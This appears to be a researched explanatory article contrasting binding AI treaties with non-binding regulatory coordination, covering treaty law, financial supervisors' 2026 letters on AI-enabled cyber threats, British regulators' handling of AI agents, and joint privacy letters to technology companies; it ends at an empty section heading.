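# Non-binding coordination among regulators on AI compared with binding treaties

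## What makes an international commitment binding

In non-binding coordination on artificial intelligence (AI), governments and their regulators settle what they want from AI companies, or from each other, without making international law. They send letters, sign joint statements and collect voluntary promises. The main alternative is a treaty, which binds the states that join it and often needs a vote in parliament first. Officials have so far handled most AI questions through non-binding coordination. People disagree about whether that is good enough, partly because lawyers use the word "binding" in a narrower sense than most other people.

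### Treaties and soft law

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the rules on treaties. It entered into force, meaning that it began to bind its parties, on 27 January 1980. Article 2 defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a protocol or a pair of letters can be a treaty. (Lawyers also use the word for such agreements with international organisations, which the 1969 text does not cover.) A signature is often not enough to bind a state, because many treaties also require ratification, the act by which a state gives its consent at the international level, in many countries after parliament has voted. Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds its parties, and they must perform it in good faith, a rule known as *pacta sunt servanda* ("agreements must be kept").

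Soft law means written norms or commitments that are meant to guide behaviour but are not binding under international law. Most guidelines and codes of conduct are soft law, and so are joint statements, in which several governments or authorities declare a shared view or intention. Some political scientists also call a vaguely worded treaty "soft", which is confusing because a vague treaty is still binding.

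*The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) sets out what a state takes on when it chooses a treaty. A state that breaks a treaty and injures another owes reparation, which means restoring the earlier situation if it can, and otherwise paying or apologising, depending on the harm. The injured state can press its claim through diplomacy or before any court that both sides have accepted. It can also retaliate in proportion, for instance by withdrawing trade concessions. In such a dispute, a government can't just plead that its interests have changed and has to argue from the treaty's text, purpose and exceptions. Under a non-binding text, other governments can complain and apply political pressure, but they have no legal claim.

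Abbott and colleagues left open whether the distinction between binding and non-binding texts makes a large difference in practice when no court can rule on the treaty. As indirect evidence that it does, they noted that states take a lot of care over which kind of text they sign.

### Binding abroad, binding at home, and obeyed

A commitment that binds in international law creates a duty towards other states, while a rule that binds in domestic law is applied by a country's courts and agencies to people and firms. Either can exist without the other. Article 27 of the *Vienna Convention* bars a state from citing its own law as an excuse for failing to perform a treaty, so a government can comply fully with its domestic statutes and still breach the treaty.

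An agreement with no binding force between states can still have binding effects in the domestic law of one or all of them. Fife (2026) noted this in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, speaking for a drafting committee of the International Law Commission, the United Nations (UN) body of legal experts that develops and codifies international law. For example, international capital standards for banks become binding domestically once national authorities write them into their own regulations. A related case is the supervisory letter, in which a regulator tells the firms it oversees (or other authorities) what it expects or fears. The letter is not a new rule, but it often shows a firm how its supervisor interprets a binding domestic rule.

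Whether a commitment is legally binding is a separate question from whether states comply with it. Abbott and colleagues deliberately left compliance out of their definition of legalization, because if "legal" already meant "obeyed", nobody could investigate whether making a commitment legal leads more states to keep it. Arguments about AI treaties often confuse the two, with one side treating "non-binding" as a synonym for "useless" and the other treating "binding" as a synonym for "effective". The legal form of a text cannot settle either claim, because both are about behaviour.

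### Who can commit a state

Articles 7 and 8 of the *Vienna Convention* set out who can bind a state to a treaty. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so by virtue of their office. Most others need "full powers", a document in which the competent authority designates them to negotiate the text or express the state's consent. The document is not required if the practice of the states concerned shows that they meant to do without it. If someone signs without authority, the signature has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

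A minister for digital affairs or the head of a financial regulator or data protection agency does not normally have the power to bind the state by treaty. Their authority comes from domestic law, which lets them license, inspect or fine within their own country. A memorandum between two regulators is therefore ordinarily read as a statement of how each intends to use powers it already has. Abbott and colleagues observed that many working agreements among national agencies explicitly disclaim legal force.

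Agencies that deal with each other often may form a regulator network, a standing group that coordinates directly, without a treaty between their states. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the capital standards mentioned above, is the best-known example. Members can move quickly because their agreements don't need ratification, but for the same reason they cannot promise one another new legislation.

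Santalova's *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* describes an argument inside the International Law Commission in 2026 over whether its work should cover these texts at all. One side wanted to deal only with central governments, because only their agreements are likely to be confused with treaties. The other side pointed out that agencies and cities sign many agreements with foreign counterparts, often without specific authorisation. The second side won, and the Commission's draft now covers "organs of the government, territorial units and agencies".

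### Three scales for any commitment

Abbott and colleagues proposed comparing international commitments on three scales that can vary independently. These allow finer comparisons than the yes-or-no decision a judge has to make about whether a text is binding. *Obligation* is how far a commitment is legally binding. *Precision* is how exactly its wording defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is how far a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, may interpret, apply or enforce it.

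| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory letter | Low | Varies | Low |
| Leaders' statement | Low | Low | Low |
| Basel capital standard | Low | High | Low |
| Framework treaty | High | Low | Low |

Two of these rows follow Abbott and colleagues directly. They rated the Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies, low on every dimension. They rated the 1985 Vienna ozone convention high only on obligation. Like the Council of Europe's convention on AI, it is a framework treaty, which sets general aims and leaves the details for later. The Basel standard is not in their table but fits their category of technical standards. The supervisory letter fits least well because it is barely an international commitment, yet the supervisor who sends it may be able to fine the firm that receives it.

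Drafters have many ways to limit what a treaty requires. Parties to the UN climate convention must act on emissions, but only after considering their own "development priorities, objectives, and circumstances". Most arms control treaties let a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. Members of the International Monetary Fund need only "endeavor" to follow certain economic policies. Abbott and colleagues thought some treaty provisions were too general for anyone to meaningfully check compliance. By contrast, Agenda 21, the environmental plan that governments adopted at Rio in 1992, was very detailed but not binding.

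A precise rule does not necessarily change behavior. "The Concept of Legalization" gives the example, in a footnote, of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour. A sign setting a limit of 55 would not slow them down, but a sign reading "drive slowly" might bring them down to 40.

### Minutes that turned out to be a treaty

Qatar and Bahrain had long disputed islands, shoals and a sea boundary, and the King of Saudi Arabia began mediating in 1976. In December 1987 both accepted, by letter, a Saudi proposal to send the whole dispute to the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, but they failed to agree on what to ask it. At a Gulf summit in Doha in December 1990, the foreign ministers of the three countries signed a short document headed "Minutes". The document reaffirmed what the two sides had agreed before and extended the Saudi mediation until May 1991,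 after which the parties could take the matter to the Court. The mediation produced no settlement by May, and Qatar filed a case in July.

Bahrain objected that the Minutes were only a record of negotiations. Its foreign minister stated that he had been willing to sign only a political understanding and had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He added that he could not have done so, because under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory takes effect only once it becomes a law.

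In *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), Bahrain argued that minutes signed by its foreign minister were not a binding agreement. The International Court of Justice rejected this by 15 votes to 1. It held that a document's status depends on its actual terms and the circumstances in which the parties drew it up, not on its title, and that even a joint communiqué can be an international agreement. The Minutes did more than summarise a discussion, because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some of them with immediate effect. Having signed such a text, the minister could not later say that he had meant something else, and the Court saw no need to look into what he or his Qatari counterpart had intended.

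Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the Minutes with the UN, as Article 102 of the UN Charter requires for treaties. This did not help Bahrain's case, because an unregistered agreement is still binding, although a party cannot invoke it before a UN organ.

The 1994 ruling left open whether Qatar could bring the case to the Court alone. Bahrain had insisted on changing "either of the two parties" to "the two parties" in the draft, and the effect of that change was still in dispute. The judges gave both states until 30 November to submit the whole dispute. The holding is still uncomfortable for anyone who drafts joint statements, because a foreign minister who signs a text that says "the following was agreed" and lists dated undertakings may have made a treaty, even if he does not believe he is making one.

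### A summit text that was not a treaty

Governments had shown how to avoid this fifteen years before Doha. On 1 August 1975, the leaders of 35 countries from both Cold War blocs and neutral Europe signed the *Final Act of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe* (1975) in Helsinki. It dealt with matters as serious as borders, the use of force, human rights and economic cooperation. The signatories had full authority to bind their states but chose not to.

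The choice not to make a binding treaty is visible throughout the *Final Act*. It calls the signatories "participating States" rather than "parties", and they declare what they "will" do, where treaty drafters would normally write "shall". In the tenth principle, they declare that they will fulfil their obligations under international law in good faith, and add in a separate clause that they will "pay due regard to and implement" the Final Act, which places it outside those obligations. Another passage states that the declaration does not affect their existing rights and obligations. At the end, the leaders asked Finland to send the text to the UN Secretary-General but stated that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter. Abbott and colleagues took the statement about registration as the signal that international law did not govern the agreement.

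Late registration did not change the legal status of the Doha minutes, because a missing registration is weak evidence of what two governments agreed. The Helsinki Final Act stated that it could not be registered, which is very good evidence that the governments did not intend it to be legally binding. Its drafters did not have to be vague to keep it non-binding, since Abbott and colleagues judged the text moderately precise.

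### A pair of diplomatic notes

Not all governments take such care. Britain and Rwanda began their asylum partnership in April 2022 with a memorandum of understanding that was not binding in international law, and moved to a treaty in December 2023. After a change of government in July 2024, Britain wanted to leave the partnership. In a diplomatic note on 13 November 2024, it asked Rwanda to forgo payments of £50 million due in April 2025 and April 2026. Rwanda replied the next day that the arrangements were "acceptable". In February 2025, after Britain had announced measures against it over the conflict in eastern Congo, Rwanda declared the arrangement rescinded, and it later brought a claim.

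According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), the arbitrators could not decide the point from the two notes alone, so they considered the circumstances: draft notes, e-mails and each side's record of a telephone call between ministers. Rwanda's own record stated that the note, once approved, "would be legally binding for both parties". The majority concluded that the exchange had amended a binding financial agreement and that Rwanda could not undo it alone. Different e-mails could plausibly have led to the opposite result. In *Dissenting and Separate Opinion*, Abdel Wahab (2026) disputed that the notes met the Vienna Convention's test for agreements made by exchanging documents.

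### The International Law Commission's draft

The International Law Commission has been working on this problem since 2023, when it took up "non-legally binding international agreements" and made the French lawyer Mathias Forteau its special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. Forteau (2025), in *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements*, proposed six draft conclusions. A UN funding crisis shortened that year's session, so the Commission postponed the full debate until May 2026. After the debate, it provisionally adopted five conclusions.

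The central principle is that an agreement binds only if its participants intend to be legally bound. This is closer than it looks to the approach of the judges in Qatar's case, who declined to ask what the ministers had intended. As Fife explained, the drafters meant a single, common intention of the participants, which a reader can establish from the text, the circumstances and later conduct taken together. That is different from a minister's private understanding.

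Members disagreed more over disclaimers. Forteau first proposed that an express statement by all the parties that their agreement is not binding is "sufficient" to identify their intention. He softened this after comments from governments and other members, and the adopted wording is "normally sufficient". The drafters did not want a disclaimer to be automatically decisive, since the same text might also contain a procedure for settling legal disputes. Some members wanted at least a presumption that a text with a disclaimer is not binding, but others opposed it. Leaving out a disclaimer does not make a text binding either.

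Santalova mentioned two maritime codes of conduct, the Yaoundé Code and the Jeddah Amendment, that are expressly non-binding except for one provision each. In his third report, Forteau took the view that a single binding provision turns the whole text into a treaty. When colleagues raised these examples, he said he would deal with such exceptions in the commentary.

The International Law Commission (2026) issued its report on 14 September, and government lawyers debated it at the UN from 26 to 28 October, as listed in the Sixth Committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026). The conclusions are meant to provide "elements of clarification" and are not law. A list of indicators for texts with no express clause, probably the part practitioners want most, is due in 2027. Forteau also plans to propose conclusions on the legal effects that a non-binding agreement can still have,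 for example as evidence of how states read an existing treaty or as a step towards customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of state practice. Members were warier of the idea that a government might lose the right to reverse a position it had taken in such a text.

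## How a supervisor's letter changes what firms do

A regulator's letter can change what a bank does even though the letter has no legal force. The regulator states what it expects and ties that expectation to a rule that already binds the bank. Examiners then ask the bank what it has done. If the answers are poor, the regulator can penalize the bank under the existing rule, so the bank has reason to take the letter seriously.

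Financial authorities used this method repeatedly in 2026, after frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) became good enough at finding and exploiting software flaws to threaten banks.

### The European Central Bank's letter to banks

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. On 7 July 2026 the chair of its Supervisory Board sent their chief executives a letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). She asked each bank to assess without delay how these threats affected it, and to draw up an action plan with concrete measures, resources, responsibilities and dates. In the short term, she wanted banks to fix more software flaws and fix them faster, monitor their systems more closely, and check that their controls on suppliers were still adequate. In the longer term, she wanted them to replace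 outdated technology and get better at recovering from attacks.

The binding rule behind the letter is the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU regulation on how financial firms manage their technology risks, which has applied since January 2025. Buch wrote that DORA's requirements remained valid and that the plan she requested was in line with them. Linklaters' *ECB tells EU banks to submit AI defence plans* (2026) says that the ECB "leverages DORA". On Abbott and colleagues' scales, DORA is high on obligation, but many of its provisions are general. For example, it requires a bank to manage flaws in its software but lets the bank decide how quickly to install a given fix. The letter makes this already binding duty more precise.

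The letter also involves each large bank's Joint Supervisory Team, a group of ECB and national officials who supervise that bank all year round. Each bank had to send its plan to this team by 31 October, and the team would then discuss the plan with the bank and monitor its progress. Buch also told banks to deal promptly with open findings, which are weaknesses that supervisors had already recorded during inspections or in a 2024 test of how banks would cope with a cyberattack. This may be the most forceful part of the letter, because a bank can't easily dispute that a weakness matters when its supervisor has already recorded it.

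A bank that ignored the letter would not have broken any law just by doing so, but the ECB could use its formal powers to demand information or order the bank to fix its weaknesses. The ECB can also fine a bank up to 10% of annual turnover for breaching directly applicable EU law, though it would have to show a breach of DORA itself, not just a missed deadline in a letter. Most disagreements probably never get that far. The ECB reviews every large bank each year and can raise its capital requirement if its controls look weak, so a bank has good reasons to stay on reasonable terms with its supervisory team.

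A bank that thinks a new rule is unlawful can challenge it in court, but it has much less to challenge in a letter that takes its force from existing rules and formally changes nothing. The ECB kept some flexibility by offering many of the detailed actions in the letter's annex only "for consideration". These include dividing networks into segments so that an intruder can't move around freely, and rehearsing for attacks through a supplier.

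The letter's one documented immediate effect was on the supervisors. To free up banks' technology staff, the ECB postponed its annual questionnaire on technology risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to some inspections. The effect on banks is harder to establish, because even a plan filed on time only states what a bank intends to do. The ECB promised to compare the plans and share its conclusions with the banks, but it did not promise to publish them, so outsiders may have to wait for later inspections or incidents to learn whether banks patch faster.

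### A British statement with no new expectations

British authorities had acted earlier and asked for less. On 15 May 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, issued a joint statement with the Bank of England and the Treasury. They wrote that frontier models already had greater cyber capabilities than a skilled practitioner, and worked faster and at lower cost. They wanted boards to understand the risk well enough to set strategy. They also wanted firms to be able to fix flaws at scale, manage third-party software, limit what an attacker could reach and recover quickly.

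The statement contains the word "should" many times, but the three authorities said in a footnote that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations". They said it brought together and reinforced existing messages, and tied it to the operational resilience rules that already applied to British firms.

One likely reason regulators publish expectations but deny that they are new is speed, since they usually have to consult the public before they change their rules. The denial also protects firms to some extent, because a supervisor can't fairly treat the statement as a separate rulebook. Still, after May, a board that had never discussed AI-enabled attacks could hardly claim that it hadn't been warned, and examiners can take that into account when they judge whether the firm met the older rules.

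The British statement is weaker than the ECB's letter at the examination stage. The authorities did not set a deadline or ask for a plan. They said they would keep monitoring developments and talk to firms through an industry resilience group. An individual supervisor may well have asked a bank for more in private, but the statement did not commit any supervisor to doing so.

### Authorities citing one another

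The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) watches for threats to the EU's financial system as a whole, and most of its members come from central banks and supervisors. It adopted its formal *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) on 25 June and published it on 7 July, the same day as the ECB's letter. The ESRB addressed the warning mainly to other authorities. It wanted them to reflect the risk in their supervision, within their mandates, and to make sure that the boards of financial firms were committed to dealing with it. The ESRB cannot order any of this. EU law obliges recipients of a formal ESRB recommendation to act or justify not acting, but a warning does not trigger that duty.

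The warning and the ECB's letter support each other. Buch cited the warning as a reason for banks to act immediately. The ESRB's warning is dated twelve days before the letter, yet it gives the ECB's request, including the 31 October deadline, as an example of what authorities were already doing. The two bodies evidently coordinated their texts, which is unsurprising because the ECB's president also chairs the ESRB. In its press release, *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB welcomed the letter and disclosed that it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June.

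Buch also attached a list of thirteen references, including the British joint statement and guidance from Singapore, Canada and Australia. These foreign texts have no legal force in the euro area, and the ECB did not tell banks to follow them. But a German or Spanish bank writing its plan now had the British statement on a reading list from its own supervisor. A non-binding text can thus gain some influence in a country whose authorities had no part in writing it, without any agreement between governments.

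The three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs), which coordinate the national supervisors of banking, insurance and securities markets, then backed the warning in July. They promised to work with national authorities on clear and consistent expectations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESRB warning on frontier AI models and ECB writes to significant institutions* (2026). Their full statement, *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), followed on 31 July. It cited the ESRB, the ECB, the EU's cybersecurity agency and the International Monetary Fund, and repeated two sentences of Buch's letter almost word for word. It added that other authorities "may set their supervisory expectations accordingly".

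That sentence matters because the ECB had written only to large banks. Through their statement, the ESAs extended much the same message to insurers, investment firms and smaller banks, and gave their national supervisors a common text. Most of the statement is an annex of examples, such as scanning for flaws continuously instead of periodically and keeping backups safe from an attack on the main system. The ESAs wrote that the annex "does not establish additional requirements" and that nobody should treat it as a comprehensive checklist. ESMA (2026), the securities authority among the three, nevertheless encouraged firms and supervisors to use the statement as a basis for their discussions. An insurer can reject an item in the annex, but it will probably have to explain what it does instead.

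The last of the summer's texts was addressed to governments. Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions. He wrote to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20, a group of large economies, before they met in Asheville, North Carolina. *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns* (Vasques, 2026) dates the letter to 28 August, and the FSB published it on 31 August.

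AI was only one of Bailey's subjects, alongside sovereign debt, private credit and heavy borrowing in equity markets. According to the summary of his letter in FSB (2026), he wanted governments to prioritise the safe release and use of new AI models. He asked financial firms for strong recovery plans and resilient suppliers, much as the earlier texts had. The FSB promised only to consider what it could do within its mandate.

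| Text, 2026 | Addressed to | Main request | Existing binding rules cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, Bank of England and Treasury, 15 May | British financial firms | Prepare for AI-enabled attacks | Operational resilience rules |
| ESRB, 25 June | Mainly EU and national authorities | Reflect the risk in supervision | DORA, AI Act, Cyber Resilience Act |
| Buch for the ECB, 7 July | Largest euro area banks | Action plan by 31 October | DORA |
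| ESAs, 31 July | EU financial firms and their supervisors | Adjust technology risk controls | DORA, AI Act |
| FSB chair, 31 August | G20 ministers and governors | Support safe model release | None in the FSB's summary |

The five texts, which appeared in under four months, are only partly independent judgements that the danger is serious. Bailey's central bank co-signed the first and he signed the last, and ECB officials helped with at least two of the others. Their agreement is therefore better evidence of coordination than of the size of the risk. But coordination matters more to a bank, because a firm that operates in London, Frankfurt and Milan is likely to face similar questions in all three.

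### Suppliers, AI developers and missing data

Financial authorities can give non-binding texts force only through laws they have the power to apply. They supervise banks, insurers and market operators, but the risk these texts describe comes largely from companies they do not supervise.

The ESAs have some power over suppliers. DORA lets them oversee technology companies they have designated as critical to the financial sector. The first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The ESAs reported that they had already asked relevant suppliers how they were identifying and managing the new risks, and had used the answers in planning their oversight for 2027. They expect to cover AI-enabled threats in their examinations that year. DORA allows them to impose periodic penalties on a supplier that refuses to provide information, but the improvements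 they call for are formally only recommendations. If the supplier doesn't follow them, national supervisors can ultimately require financial firms to suspend their use of the service.

Outside that arrangement, the authorities have to influence suppliers through the banks that buy from them. Buch reminded banks that they remain "fully accountable" for risks from outsourced technology services. A bank can therefore feel pressure to require faster patching in its contracts, and the supplier may agree because it wants the business. This works less well when the supplier is much larger than the bank or the software has no supplier to negotiate with, as with many open-source components.

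A supervisor's letter works worst with the companies that build frontier models. An AI developer can create the risk without having any contract with the bank that suffers the attack. The ESRB acknowledged that single firms could not defend themselves effectively without help from AI providers, software companies and open-source maintainers. One reason it gave is that if researchers find too many critical flaws at once, a bank has to choose between staying exposed and installing fixes with less testing, which could itself cause an outage. A supervisor can tell the bank to patch faster, but can't use DORA to make a developer delay a model until software companies have fixed the flaws.

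The ESRB also wanted EU institutions to get adequate access to new frontier models, because defenders can use them to find flaws in their own systems before attackers do. Developers had restricted access to some of the most capable models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026) reported that eurozone banks had no access at the time. The ECB was asking banks to prepare for attacks using models they could not use themselves, and neither the letter nor the warning could give them access.

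This helps to explain why Bailey raised model release with the G20. Bank supervisors generally cannot propose laws on AI developers, but finance ministers belong to governments that can. The FSB cannot penalize a minister who does nothing, though, so Bailey's letter was an appeal in a way that Buch's was not.

Another limit is that supervisors often don't know enough to ask good questions. A Cambridge survey of April 2026 found that 24% of authorities collect data on AI adoption in industry. An authority without such data can still send a letter, but it will struggle to tell which firms are most exposed or whether anything changed afterwards. The ECB's request for written plans partly fixes this for large banks, but a general statement with no reporting requirement gives an authority little new information.

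### A letter from regulators to ministers

In November 2026, four British regulators tried a different approach to personal AI agents, which can shop, book travel or send email for a user. The FCA, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom, work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF).

On 30 October the four regulators issued a joint statement, the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), on how existing law applies to these products. On 16 November they published a letter to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the minister for AI. According to DRCF (2026), the letter was meant to update ministers on the regulators' joint work and to set out what the regulators expected of firms bringing agents to market.

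Letters usually go from ministers to regulators. In *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle, as secretaries of state, asked 19 regulators each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on progress every year. Ministers can follow up such a request because they answer to parliament for the system in which regulators work, but regulators have no comparable power over ministers. The November letter could inform ministers and, because it was public, make it harder for them to say later that they had not known.

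It was also aimed at the companies. Loosemore (2026), in *Latest Agentic Score*, quoted the regulators' complaint that "engagement has not been consistently early or open across the relevant regulators", although some firms had done better. The regulators wanted companies to approach them "early and openly" before launching. They depend more on companies approaching them than bank regulators do, because a large bank has a permanent supervisory team that will ask about the letter at the next meeting, while a technology company launching a consumer product does not.

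Loosemore thought the regulators had done more than the government. To his knowledge, no senior figure had published a position on how public services would deal with AI agents acting for citizens, and he worried that technology companies would decide this by default. His criticism shows that a letter to the government can do little by itself, because only the government could set that position.

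### What Meta changed and what it promised

Meta launched its personal agent Muse in Britain on 24 November, eight days after the letter. The launch is a rare chance to check what a company did while regulators were pressing it without making new rules.

The CMA reported one actual change. According to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026), the authority began talking to Meta weeks before the launch, and Meta then "changed its terms and conditions to make them fairer for consumers". Radar Digital described the changes as "required" in its headline, but the CMA wrote only that Meta made them after the talks. The CMA did not say which clauses changed or publish the two versions side by side, so outsiders cannot judge how large the change was. It also did not formally approve Muse, and it left open the possibility of acting later.

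The joint letter probably did not cause the change, since the talks had begun before the regulators published it. The consumer law behind the talks is a better explanation. CMA (2026) pointed out that ordinary consumer law applies to AI agents, so a company must not mislead customers or leave out key information, and its terms must be fair. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a firm has broken consumer law without first going to court, and to fine the firm up to 10% of global turnover.

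The CMA has used that power. In *Direct consumer enforcement*, Cochrane (2026) counted more than £11.8 million in fines and £2.3 million in ordered refunds and compensation between April and mid-October 2026, along with six new investigations. Those sums are small for a company of Meta's size, but the maximum fine is not, and the cases show the CMA is willing to act. This doesn't prove why Meta changed its terms, but it does mean that Meta's lawyers had an ordinary legal reason to take the CMA seriously.

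The ICO's *Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse* (2026) records that Meta committed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme, so that the regulator could examine the technology, the user experience and feedback as the product develops. No law required this commitment, and its value depends on reports that Meta had yet to deliver when the ICO announced it. "Voluntary" is slightly misleading, though, because British data protection law lets the ICO demand information by formal notice, so a company that offers reports may be choosing a friendlier way to reach a similar result.

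The FCA described where its authority begins. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), first published the day before Meta launched Muse in Britain, sets out expectations for technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. The News International's *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (2026) reports the FCA's warning that a company cannot escape financial rules by calling itself a technology provider if its product carries out regulated activities, which can include giving financial advice or making payments. In Britain it is a criminal offence to carry on a regulated activity without authorisation or an exemption, so this expectation can have force even for a company that the FCA has never supervised, but only if the company's agent carries out regulated activities.

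### The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has direct powers over frontier AI developers. It oversees the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Formal requests for information under the AI Act work differently from supervisory letters. Article 91 empowers the Commission to request documents and information from the provider of a general-purpose model. A formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, what information the Commission wants and by when, and which fines apply to a false or incomplete answer. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 has allowed the Commission to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

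A developer that ignores a formal request under Article 91, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined for that alone, even if its model meets every other rule. The ECB, by contrast, would have needed a further legal step before it could punish a bank for not sending an action plan.

A request comes early in the process and does not accuse the company of breaking the law. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It can also require the provider to comply with its obligations or reduce a serious risk, and as a last resort to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that answers a request has cooperated with the investigation, but its answer is not evidence that it made a model safer, just as a bank's action plan is not evidence that the bank has fixed its software.

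The AI Act could in time give European regulators rules to cite in letters to AI developers, as DORA does in letters to banks. The ESRB and the ESAs have cited the Act's stricter rules for models with systemic risk, although neither enforces them. Regulators in many other places have no such law to cite. Wealth Professional's *Frontier AI is outpacing finance's defences, Watchdog chair warns G20* reports that, according to Bailey's letter, many countries still lack rules for deploying advanced models.

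## Joint letters from several regulators to technology companies

Few technology companies have the kind of permanent supervisor that large euro area banks have. A company with users in a hundred countries falls under dozens of privacy regulators, each with authority only in its own territory, and some of them can't issue fines. For more than a decade, these regulators have sometimes sent companies joint letters.

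A joint letter saves work on both sides, because the company can write one reply for all the signatories. The company also learns that the signatories agree on the points in the letter, so it can't expect one of them to be more lenient. No regulator gives up any power by signing, since each can still investigate under its own law. But the company has no legal duty to answer a joint letter, whereas it would have to answer a formal request under the EU's AI Act.

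| Subject and date | Signatories | Sent to | Deadline | Who answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Glass, June 2013 | 37 | Google | None | Google |
| Libra, August 2019 | 7 | Facebook's currency project | None | Libra Association, in the press |
| Video calls, July 2020 | 6 | Microsoft, Google, Cisco, Zoom, Houseparty | 30 September | All but Houseparty |
| Data scraping, August 2023 | 12, later 16 | Alphabet, ByteDance, Meta, Microsoft, Sina, X | One month | "Several" |
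| AI images, February 2026 | 61 | No named company | None | No reply requested |

### Google Glass and Libra

On 18 June 2013, Canada's privacy commissioner and 36 counterparts wrote to Google's chief executive about Google Glass, a pair of internet-connected glasses with a camera that the company was testing. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Data protection authorities urge Google to address Google Glass concerns* (2013) contains the text. Ten people signed the letter, one of them on behalf of the EU's national authorities. The regulators complained that most of what they knew about Glass came from the media and Google's own publicity. They asked eight questions, including whether Google would share a privacy risk assessment and let them test the device.

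Google sent all of them a single reply nine days later, which the Canadian office published as *Response from Google to data protection authorities regarding Google Glass* (2013). Google's privacy counsel explained that wearers had to speak or press a button to take a photo, and that the screen then lit up. He did not offer a risk assessment or a demonstration. He wrote that Google would not approve facial recognition apps "at this time", but the regulators had already mentioned Google's decision against facial recognition in their letter. Google had told members of the US Congress on 7 June that it planned no changes to its privacy policy for Glass, according to TechRadar's *Google Glass privacy policy won't change ahead of launch*.

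Canadian Lawyer's *Stoddart to meet Google officials about concerns with Glass product* reported that Google had agreed to meet the Canadian office. Such access was a large part of what the regulators wanted, but neither the letter nor the reply indicates a change in the product.

The letter about Libra, a digital currency that Facebook and its partners announced in June 2019, produced less. Seven officials, from Albania, Australia, Britain, Burkina Faso, Canada, the EU and the United States, published their questions in August as the *Joint statement on global privacy expectations of the Libra network* (2019). They asked, for example, how Libra would stop its members from re-identifying people in shared data. They also said that each authority might follow up separately.

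Two days later, TechCentral reported a response from the Libra Association, the group running the project. Its head of policy called the questions "thoughtful" and acknowledged that Libra had to meet global privacy requirements, but did not answer them one by one. The article's most specific assurance was that Libra's digital wallet would not share account data with Facebook, but this came from testimony to the US Senate in July, before the regulators wrote. Libra's backers sold what was left of it in early 2022, after resistance mainly from financial authorities. Because it never launched, nobody could check whether it would have kept its privacy promises.

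### The video-calling letter

The letter to video-calling companies has the fullest public record. It came out of the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide forum of privacy regulators. The Assembly's *International Enforcement Cooperation Working Group Report* (2020) describes how some members met in a confidential "safe space" session in May 2020, when the pandemic had moved much of daily life onto video calls. They compared research and regulatory work, and judged that a coordinated approach to the companies would be effective and quick.

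Six of them (Australia, Britain, Canada, Gibraltar, Hong Kong and Switzerland) then drafted an open letter setting out principles on security, default settings, unexpected uses, transparency and users' control. They expected providers generally to offer strong passwords, two-factor authentication and effective end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the provider from listening in. They promised to share the replies among themselves, so Gibraltar's regulator could see answers from Microsoft and Google that it might have struggled to get alone.

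Four companies replied and then joined video calls with the regulators. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Observations following the joint statement on global privacy expectations* (2021), the fifth, Houseparty, did not respond to the six regulators, even after they named it in a press release in December 2020. It did give detailed answers to one of the six, the UK's ICO, which was making separate enquiries and recommended steps to improve the company's compliance with data protection law. A likely reason for the difference is that the ICO can demand information and impose fines. In September 2021 Houseparty announced that it was closing the service for business reasons.

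In *Observations*, the six regulators praised practices such as virtual waiting rooms and having cameras off by default. They also asked companies to offer end-to-end encryption to free as well as paying users, and to get users' express agreement before using their data for targeted advertising. But the regulators had not formally investigated any of the services, and relied on what the companies reported or, in some cases, demonstrated.

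Self-reporting was a weakness here because one of the four companies, Zoom, had a poor record on this subject. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which co-chaired the working group but did not sign the letter, accused Zoom of misleading users for years about its encryption. In November 2020 the FTC announced a settlement that required Zoom to run a security programme and submit to outside assessments.

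### The statements on data scraping

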